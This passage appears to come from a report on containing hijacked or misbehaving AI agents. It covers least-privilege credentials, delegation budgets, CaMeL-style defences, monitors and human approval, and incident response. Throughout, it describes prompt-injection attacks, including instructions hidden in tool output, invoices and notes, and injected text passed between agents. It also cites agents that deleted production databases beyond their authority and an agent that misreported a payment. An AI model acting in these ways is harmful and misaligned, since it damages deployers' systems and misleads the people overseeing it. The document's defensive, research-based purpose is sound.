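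Severity ratings also depend on the scoring system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS and with OWASP's older method for rating risks. Six threats were critical under the OWASP method, but none were under CVSS. The results differ partly because CVSS takes into account whether a user has to do something for the attack to work, while the OWASP method takes into account what the attacker stands to gain.

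Some serious incidents may have no CVSS score. The agents that deleted live databases used access that the systems accepted as valid, so there may have been no conventional software flaw to score.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) indexes 451 of its 487 records using the codes from OWASP's list of ten risks for agent applications, but it warns against reading the codes as severity scores or estimates of real-world risk. It gives more than one code to 350 of the records because a single incident often involves several mechanisms. The number of records under a code shows how often that mechanism appears in the registry, which includes research demonstrations as well as real incidents.

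## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

When an alarm would come too late, the deployer has to make the harmful action impossible in advance or limit its effects. Better models reduce the need for this but don't remove it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition in which attackers made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

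Steve Wilson, who started OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, takes the same view in a statement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). He wants security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

Such a control has to work whatever the model outputs, unlike the written code freeze that failed to stop Replit's agent. Muruaga proposes a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, checks every call, and keeps any call it refuses from reaching the tool.

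### Least privilege for agents

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The principle is much older than AI agents, but it is harder to apply to them because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps an agent will take. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends three measures that work together.

Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in a trusted register. If ten agents share a key, a service can't identify which of them made a request, and the deployer can't revoke one agent's key without cutting off the other nine.

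Credentials should cover only the current task and expire when it ends. Any extra rights granted for a subtask should expire when the subtask ends. The npm token that Cline failed to revoke still worked eight days later, but a token valid for a single release would have expired by then. Short lifetimes help less if the attacker still controls the system that issues the tokens, because the attacker can use it to get new ones.

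A central service should also authorise every request when the agent makes it, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions. When the request is a payment, the service has to check the details of that payment, including the recipient, the amount and the task it belongs to. As the procurement case showed, repeatedly checking only whether the agent may make payments achieves little.

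The Frontier Model Forum describes some existing products that let users grant an agent one-time access to sensitive information, or run it "logged out", without the user's credentials. It also notes a difficulty with permissions that expire after each task. Many people want agents for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, and expiry adds little protection if the agent needs the same access again the next day.

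### The procurement agent with less authority

Suppose the company divides the procurement agent's work among three agents. One checks deliveries, another drafts contract changes, and the last prepares payments. The attacker again controls a minor tool that looks up delivery dates, and only the delivery agent uses it.

| What the attacker tries | One agent with broad access | Delivery agent with narrow access |
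|---|---|---|
| Give the agent malicious instructions through the tool | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Open the contract files | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent has no permission to read contracts |
| Change a contract | Succeeds | Fails, because only the contract agent can draft changes |
| Approve a payment | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent's credential covers only delivery records |
| Report that goods have arrived when they haven't | Succeeds | Succeeds |

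The hijack works in both cases, but the narrow permissions stop the three most damaging steps. Each refusal also leaves a log entry showing that a delivery agent requested something its job doesn't require. In the original scenario, the log showed only routine work.

The false delivery report still gets through, and if the payment agent relies on it, the company may pay for goods that never arrived. The payment service can compare the amount with the order and the account with the supplier register, which prevents the attacker from redirecting the money. But it can't check what is in the warehouse, so a dishonest supplier could profit from the false report.

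An attacker could also hijack the payment agent directly by hiding instructions in an invoice. If the agent's credential covers only one $4,000 order, payable to the supplier's registered account, the attacker can at most trigger that payment. But if someone has already planted false bank details in the register, the payment passes every check and goes to the wrong account.

### Delegation that can only narrow

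An orchestrator that hands work to a sub-agent usually hands over some authority too. Muruaga notes that existing standards can record who delegated to whom, but they don't compute a smaller set of permissions at each handover. In Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, software outside the agents computes that set and includes only the permissions that both the parent and the sub-agent's own role allow. If the parent may read contracts and send email, and the role allows reading contracts and making payments, the sub-agent may only read contracts. The sub-agent also inherits every prohibition that applies to its parent or its role.

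The design includes a budget for potential damage. The deployer gives each resource *r* a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. For the agent at position *i* in the chain, let *R*(*i*) be the resources it has permission to use, *β*(*i*) its ceiling, and *u*(*i*) the amount of the budget already used. Its maximal blast radius is the set of resources *r* in *R*(*i*) for which

blast(*r*) ≤ *β*(*i*) − *u*(*i*).

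Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can reach only resources that its parent could also reach. The sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, its ceiling is no higher, and whatever its parent has already used counts against that ceiling.

Muruaga's sample scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending an external email, and 0.88 for a production database. The suggested default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover. Suppose the user starts with a ceiling of 1, everyone has permission to use all five resources, and nobody has spent anything.

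| Position | Ceiling | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|
| User | 1.00 | All five |
| Orchestrator | 0.70 | Calendar entry, team document |
| Sub-agent | 0.49 | Calendar entry, team document |
| Sub-agent's own helper | 0.34 | Calendar entry |

If the orchestrator uses the team document before delegating, that takes 0.40 of the budget and leaves the sub-agent only 0.09, which isn't enough to open a calendar entry. The budget limits damage, but a badly chosen ceiling could also stop ordinary work.

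The protection also depends on the scores. Each score gives 40% weight to how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% to how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. The customer record gets 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.72, just above the orchestrator's ceiling. If someone rated the difficulty of reversal at 0.6 instead of 0.7, the score would be 0.68 and the orchestrator could reach the record. The theorem would still hold, because it requires only that every agent in the chain uses the same scores.

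Muruaga's software gave the expected result in 99 test chains of two to eight handovers. This is evidence that the program follows the model, but it doesn't show that a company will choose sensible scores. The theorem also covers only a single chain. If an orchestrator runs ten sub-agents in parallel, their combined damage stays within its budget only if it is all counted against one shared total.

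The theorem also doesn't cover influence that travels back up the chain of agents. A compromised sub-agent with little authority can return text that hijacks its parent, and the attacker can then do the wider damage that the parent's authority allows.

### The Rule of Two and forbidden combinations

Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination, as with Willison's three capabilities. In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. It says an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or have some other reliable check. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

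The Frontier Model Forum uses an email assistant to illustrate the related restriction on Willison's three capabilities. A deployer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, limit its access to the inbox, or let it write only to approved recipients. Any of these reduces the risk of a leak, but an assistant that can't read email from unknown senders is of little use to a sales team.

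The Rule of Two is easy to apply at design time, but it guards only against attackers. The PocketOS agent had only two of the properties, because it read no text from an attacker, and it still deleted a database.

Two sessions or two agents can also each comply with the rule while having all three properties between them. An agent may read a malicious web page and save a note about it, then open private files in a later session with the note in its memory. Or one agent may read untrusted text and private data, while a second agent with permission to send email acts on the first one's messages.

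Muruaga's gateway enforces a more detailed version. The deployer lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside, and the gateway tracks which actions have already occurred. Muruaga proves that if every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce one. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the difficult part is writing a complete list.

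The gateway's protection depends heavily on having a complete list of forbidden pairs. In a test on the InjecAgent benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks with the full list, but 39.9% of them succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. Longer forbidden sequences can catch an agent that reads a secret, saves it in a file and then shares the file internally. But the gateway doesn't keep its history between sessions, so it can't stop an attacker who reads data in one session and sends it in another.

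The list also can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action. In the same test, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded with the full list in place.

In another experiment, Muruaga assumed that the agent had already been hijacked. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call in the benchmark AgentDojo. With the gateway, no attempts to send data or money out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the type of attack. The gateway also reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to manipulate records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

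Most of the attacks that remained looked like part of the task. If the user has asked for a calendar event, for example, the gateway can't easily distinguish an attacker's event from the one the user wanted, because it checks the type of action and not its details. Muruaga designed both the gateway and the test, and the test didn't include an attacker who spreads harmful calls over many turns or learns from refusals.

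### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The limits described so far do not stop an attacker from choosing what the agent tries to do. CaMeL, the design that turns a user's request into restricted code, is meant to prevent this while still letting the agent work with untrusted text. Google DeepMind published it in 2025, building on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

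Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to the colleague. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files cannot be carried out, because the program has no step that deletes files and nothing in the notes can add one.

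The notes can still affect the content of a step. If the user asks the agent to email whoever chaired the meeting, an attacker who edits the notes can supply a false address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the deployer's rules, which might forbid sending a private file to an address from an untrusted document.

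This protection can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction was only a value in the orchestrator's program, so the orchestrator never read it. But the orchestrator included that value in its message to a notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to both the colleague and the attacker.

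The researchers use the term "boundary laundering" for cases where text that one agent treats as data becomes an instruction when it reaches the next. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter refuses to run a program that puts anything from a tool into that channel. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can use in its program but can't read.

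Both designs were tested on MultiAgentDojo, which splits AgentDojo's office, banking, Slack and travel tasks among specialised agents. The tests used 949 attack cases for each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
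| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL was a case of boundary laundering. Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as immunity.

Multi-CaMeL blocks one route by which a compromise spreads through conversation, but false information can still pass through the data channel. An attacker can also influence which branch of a program runs. For example, if the orchestrator's program cancels an order whenever the supplier reports a delay, a false report will cancel it. The current interpreter can miss some of these indirect influences and label the resulting value as trusted. The design covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, and extending it to agents that message one another freely or share memory remains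 an open problem.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026), another successor to CaMeL, checks the program before it runs. It translates the program into a map of all the states the program could pass through, and a standard verification tool searches that map for any path that breaks a rule. One rule is that an agent in a security team may disconnect a computer only after requesting approval. CaMeL normally checks each tool call as it happens, so an agent might work for an hour before being stopped at a forbidden step. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before the first tool call, so there is no half-finished work to undo, and it can show the planning model where the plan went wrong.

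CaMeLoT caught seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what adding CaMeLoT can do, not how often CaMeL fails in practice. CaMeLoT can't check facts known only at run time, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeL has to check those.

### Isolation, network limits, caps and delays

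*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends containing an agent in several layers. The innermost layer is a sandbox for the agent's process, followed by limits on file access, network connections, request rate and total spending. Each layer blocks different routes to harm, so a deployer needs to know which routes it leaves open.

Isolation gives an agent its own workspace, without files, caches or credentials that other agents use. It would have removed the shared cache that linked Cline's problem-sorting agent to its release system. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends denying agents write access to their logs, so a compromised agent can't erase the evidence. But isolated agents still need a way to exchange work, and that channel can carry malicious messages. The sandbox can also have flaws or depend on a service that does, which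 is how OpenAI's test agents reached the internet.

Outbound network limits let an agent contact only approved services. They block the simplest ways of leaking data and of fetching further commands from an attacker, but an approved service may pass data on. The Frontier Model Forum describes a narrower control that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. An address built to carry stolen data is normally new, so it would fail the check. Network limits have to apply wherever the request starts. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, the request came from the AI provider's computers, so a firewall at the user's company would not have stopped it. Network limits also don't protect internal systems that the agent has permission to change.

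Caps on requests work best against harm that builds up gradually. If a support agent normally opens 30 customer records an hour, a cap of 40 barely affects its work, but copying 20,000 records would take an attacker 500 hours. A cap doesn't prevent a single destructive call, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

Capping each agent's spending is not enough when many agents fail together. If 500 agents share a flaw and each has a limit of $1,000 a day, they can lose $500,000 in a day, so the company also needs a cap on their combined spending.

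A cap on messages slows an outbreak, but it may not stop one unless infected agents are also cleaned up quickly. Suppose an infected agent can contact only one new peer a day and infects half of those it contacts. If it stays infected for five days, it infects 2.5 others on average and the outbreak can grow. If someone cleans it up after one day, it infects an average of 0.5 others and the outbreak tends to die out.

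Staged writes keep an agent's changes from taking effect immediately. The agent may submit a draft that someone has to merge, or the system may keep a deleted volume for 48 hours, as Railway now does. The organisation receiving a change can also impose a delay, for example by refusing software packages published in the last few days. Delays can stop false records and malicious code from spreading if other agents and programs read only the final version. If nobody looks at the draft or notices the deletion, the delay only postpones the harm. Staging helps against disclosure only if it holds messages before they are sent.

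### What strict limits cost

Critics usually object that an agent with so many restrictions is no longer useful. The best measurements come from AgentDojo, which tests both whether an attack succeeds and whether the agent finishes its user's task. Muruaga tested the gateway and Progent, another system that enforces rules on tool calls, with the same model, and no attack succeeded against either. The table shows how many user tasks the agent completed while under attack. The gateway's results depend on a simulated person approving the actions that need approval.

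| AgentDojo tasks | No limits | Muruaga's gateway | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 59.7% |

In both sets of tasks, the agent's completion rate fell by about ten percentage points with the gateway and slightly less with Progent. Muruaga gives no attack success rate for this model without limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much either defense reduced successful attacks. Across all four sets of AgentDojo tasks, completion fell by 8.6 points with the gateway and simulated approval, and by 13.9 points with the gateway alone. With approval, it barely fell on the travel tasks but fell by 13 points on the Slack tasks. The drop came from refused work rather than delays, since the checks took less than a millisecond.

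CaMeL appears to reduce task completion more than its extension, Multi-CaMeL, does. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points from CaMeL and 0.85 from Multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran no attacks on AssetOpsBench. They did run attacks on MultiAgentDojo, where CaMeL again caused a large loss and Multi-CaMeL usually caused a smaller one.

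Most of the lost tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after seeing some data. An unrestricted agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent has to follow its original program. A fixed program can also lead to wrong answers. In several runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The parent agent used that data because its program had no step to check it.

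CaMeL can also block legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the same 17. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51, but many of the other failures came from poor plans, and the researchers didn't run the model without protection for comparison.

AgentDojo may understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness on open-ended tasks. With most of the defences tested, agents still complete more than half of their AgentDojo tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces tasks in which the agent has to adapt as it goes. On these, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with any of the defences than without them. Attacks also rarely succeeded, largely because the defences blocked too much. GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger ones may do better.

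The objection is partly right, and it is strongest for the newest models. GPT-5.5 would complete noticeably fewer tasks under CaMeL, with no measured gain on MultiAgentDojo. But a fixed set of attacks can't show what an adaptive attacker would achieve, or how much limits help when an agent misbehaves on its own, as the agents that deleted databases did.

These tests also measure only some of the limits, and they don't show how much useful work a deployer loses by using short-lived credentials, network restrictions, spending caps or delayed deletion. Huang and Zhou state that tighter containment makes an agent less capable, but they don't measure by how much. The loss is probably small for some of these limits, such as a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion.

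Limits can even make an agent more useful. Huang and Zhou cite OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, whose sandbox makes it reasonable to let the agent run without asking permission at each step. They go too far in saying that the sandbox guarantees bounded damage, since sandboxes can fail. But a developer who trusts the sandbox can leave the agent to work alone for hours, which would be reckless if it had access to production systems.

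## Detecting, stopping and undoing the damage

Some harmful actions will get past any set of limits, particularly actions that look like part of the agent's task. The deployer then has to notice what the agent did, stop it before it does more harm, and repair as much of the damage as possible.

### Signs of a compromised agent

A compromised agent does its damage through tool calls, so those are the obvious place to look for signs of compromise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording each agent's normal behaviour and raising an alert when it changes. An invoice agent should trigger an alert if it opens personnel files, sends data to an address it has never contacted or acquires a new permission. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that also looks for calls in an unexpected sequence or with contents that don't fit together. A payment made before anyone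 has matched the invoice to a purchase order would be suspicious, even if the payment looks normal by itself.

An agent's report may also differ from the logs of the systems it used. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's report about itself as a claim, not as evidence. The system that receives the agent's request keeps its own log, so checking the report against that log would reveal that an agent reported a $400 payment when the bank recorded $4,000. It wouldn't reveal that a payment went to the wrong account if the supplier register listed that account and the agent accurately reported paying it.

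Some warning signs are visible only across many runs. One agent's failed attempt to reach a blocked server may be a glitch, but 50 agents trying the same server with the same key are harder to dismiss. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends comparing behaviour across runs and deciding in advance what counts as an incident, since OpenAI's staff had seen warnings weeks before the intrusion.

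Valid credentials make the damage harder to detect, stop and undo. An intruder without a password may cause failed logins or install known malware, which conventional monitoring looks for. According to SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*, standard detection rules respond to volume, speed and known attack patterns, but an agent can exceed its task while staying within the system's normal ranges.

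An agent may also use an employee's account, which makes its actions look the same as the employee's in the log. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the identity-security vendor BeyondTrust in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. The agents ran nearly ten commands per request, and nobody had chosen those commands individually.

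### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector can perform well in a test and still be nearly useless in practice, because successful hijacks are probably rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested several detectors on records of finished sessions. One was a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent had called and features such as session length. It flagged 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of normal ones.

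Suppose attackers hijack 20 of a company's 1,000 sessions. The detector catches about 15 of the 20, but it also flags 188 of the 980 normal sessions, so analysts get about 12 false alarms for every real one. In general, if *a* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *T* the share of those that the detector flags and *F* the share of normal sessions that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

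*aT*/(*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

With *a* at 2%, that is 7.6%. In a test where half the sessions are hijacked, it would be 80%. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. The published results could therefore look far better than what a security team would see.

The table assumes attackers hijack 2% of sessions. Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user did not set. AgentDrift is a set of synthetic sessions, and AgentDojo supplies recorded runs of real models.

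| Detector and test | Hijacked sessions flagged | Normal sessions flagged | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 12 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of calls, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 3 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 13 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 18 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9 |
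| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 2 |

The AgentDrift figures are poor partly because more than a quarter of the normal sessions were deliberately made hard to distinguish from attacks. Without those sessions, the statistical model would raise between seven and eight false alarms for each real one. The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, where most of the tools were absent from their training data. A company that buys a trained detector may therefore get very different results from the vendor's. AlignmentCheck still worked on AgentDojo, but its results there may be inflated because Meta had already evaluated it on that benchmark.

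Decoys avoid much of this problem. *AgentShield* (2026) describes giving an agent fake tools that no legitimate task requires, so any call to one is suspicious. Together with other checks, the decoys detected 117 of 129 successful hijacks of GPT-4o-mini and all 125 of GPT-5-mini. There were no false alarms in 485 normal runs of GPT-4o-mini, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. However, these are old models, and an agent that breaks a rule with its ordinary tools may never call a decoy.

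### What a reviewer needs to see

Requiring a person's approval before an action can prevent harm that a detector would only find later. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Its examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

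Requiring approval gives little protection if the reviewer can't tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents handling files. In 31 of them, the agent's request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, actions went through automatically, often because users had turned off approval to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

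*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant fact may lie outside the action itself. Emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier seems harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent copied staff salaries into it two steps earlier. A useful approval request would therefore show the effect, the recipient, where the data came from and what prompted the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the user could recover from a mistake. The system must carry out exactly what the person approved and send a new request if any detail changes.

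### How often people approve without checking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. That rate could reflect careful review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of requests were safe. But in a coding study, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

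Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care what happened, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Another study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found better but still worrying results. Participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in one set-up, 46.1% in another and 66.8% in a third. The third group had written their own permission policies and saw only the actions that those policies sent to them for approval, so the study can't show that writing a policy made people less careful.

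Anthropic's users reject 39% of their agents' plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge than commands, and there are fewer of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be supervising differently rather than giving up on supervision.

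Even a careful reviewer can have too many requests to check. If a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the work takes 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. Two people working eight-hour shifts without a break couldn't finish it. At BeyondTrust's rate of nearly ten commands per request, about 200 employee requests would produce that workload.

If the company instead refers only the 40 most consequential actions to a person, that person can spend five minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this kind of budgeting because a guard that refers 500 actions a day may give worse protection than one that refers five. However, software has to choose the 40, and the person never sees the dangerous actions it misses.

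### Automatic stops

Software can review commands without getting tired. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review would have helped very little.

Other tests are less favourable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up some proposed code without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

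Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested Claude Code's auto mode on instructions of varying clarity and risk. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed. Anthropic's design lets agents edit files inside a project without a check by auto mode's classifier, so the classifier may never have checked some of the actions that were missed. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since its early version. But vague instructions are common, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

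A stop can apply to a single call, a session, everything that uses one credential, or every agent on the same model. Auto mode first refuses the call and lets the agent look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it returns control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

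Stopping an agent early matters because it can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it, as an engineer told TechTarget (*When AI agents go rogue*, 2026). But the more calls a task involves, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls in its earlier evaluation. If each of those errors ended the session and the errors were independent, a task with 250 calls would have a 63% chance of a needless shutdown (1 − 0.996^250). Auto mode usually continues after a refusal, so a false alarm normally leads only to another attempt.

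Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent is stopped while moving customer records from an old database to a new one, some records will be in each, and staff may look in the wrong place. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports a warning from the security vendor Check Point that users will also start working around stops that interrupt them too often. Check Point wants hijacked agents stopped at once and overzealous ones steered back to their task, which only works if the deployer can tell them apart in time.

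Pausing a suspicious agent is a reasonable compromise between shutting it down and letting it continue. OpenAI describes a monitor that examines a whole session, pauses it and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. For larger stops, Saul, who leads Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production and what the consequences of doing nothing would be (Saul, 2026, presentation at NIST).

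### Halting the agent and keeping the evidence

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published a guide to incidents in which highly capable agents act in ways that nobody directed. The guide mainly covers training and testing, and its definition of an incident excludes prompt injection, but its response steps also suit a hijacked agent. According to the Russian report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the steps are to isolate affected systems, revoke credentials, rebuild the compromised environment, and find the extent of the damage and its root cause.

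The deployer first has to halt the agent and all its sub-agents by stopping the harness, cancelling scheduled jobs and holding queued messages. Telling the model to stop isn't enough, because that only adds a sentence to its input. If an orchestrator keeps running, it may start replacements for the sub-agents that were shut down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, which checks that stopped agents have lost access, including when they work as a team.

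Revoking credentials cuts off anyone who has copied them. A key to an outside service has to be cancelled where it was issued, because deleting the agent's copy leaves the key valid. Lebanon24 describes a leak at OpenCode, a coding service that stored its users' keys to AI providers. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night, and only the account holders could cancel the keys. After revoking a key, someone should try it to confirm that it fails. Cline's staff, for example, deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working.

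Evidence can disappear while this is going on. Ending a process may erase input that the harness never saved, so it is better to pause the agent and copy its state if that can be done safely. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) recommends making the agent's memory store read-only, which also keeps other agents from adding to it. SC Media lists the other evidence that investigators need:

- the agent's instructions and input
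- its available tools
- its actions
- the authority it received or passed on
- its outputs and where they went
- its configuration at the time

The US guide also recommends that organisations keep a record of actions that the system refused, since these can show what the agent was trying to do. Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. TechRadar reports that Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would already have lost the relevant ones by then.

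### Tracing writes and messages

Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, says a competent team can contain an agent in minutes but needs longer to work out what it did. Investigators start with a list of everything the agent wrote or sent after it went wrong. For each item, they find out who or what read it, add to the list anything those readers then wrote, and repeat until they find nothing new.

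Suppose an agent reads the fraudulent supplier email on Monday and saves the false account number in the supplier register and in its own memory. On Tuesday, a second agent copies the number into a contract, and an employee uses the register to pay an invoice. On Wednesday, a third agent includes the contract in a report to an auditor. The first agent made only two changes, but the trace leads to six places: the register, the memory, the contract, the payment, the report and the auditor's files.

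This method overestimates the damage, because an agent may read a false record without using it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Investigators who discover a false record can then look up the payments and messages that depended on it, without having to suspect every later action. Few designs support this. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any way to roll back.

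While the trace continues, the deployer should quarantine anything that other agents or programs might load, such as altered files, memory entries, packages and unread messages. Quarantine is better than deletion at this stage, because investigators may need the originals and some suspect items will turn out to be sound. The quarantine also has to cover copies. For example, removing a package from a registry doesn't remove it from machines that have already installed it.

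### Why a restart can fail

Restarting an agent doesn't change its files, so in the supplier example it would still have the false account number in its memory. Zhang and colleagues' malicious instruction survived restarts in the same way. If someone cleaned the agent's memory but not the register, the agent would read the false number from the register.

Cleaning agents one at a time can also fail. If two agents share a poisoned file or still exchange messages, the one that is still compromised can reinfect the clean one. The deployer should therefore keep the whole group stopped until it has cleaned their memories, configuration files and shared data, and then restart them with new credentials. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, includes separate procedures for poisoned memory and for poisoned databases that agents search.

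Restoring a backup is simpler, but the result depends on when the backup was made. A backup made after the poisoning brings the false entry back, while an older one discards legitimate work. Even a clean backup has no record of what the agent did afterwards, so the restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this danger and a related one, in which restoring an old state revives an approval that the agent has already used.

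The same problem arises if stopping the agent cuts off the reply to a payment request. Repeating the request could pay the supplier twice, and assuming it succeeded could leave the supplier unpaid. It is safest to treat the result as unknown until the payment service confirms what happened.

### Rolling back and compensating

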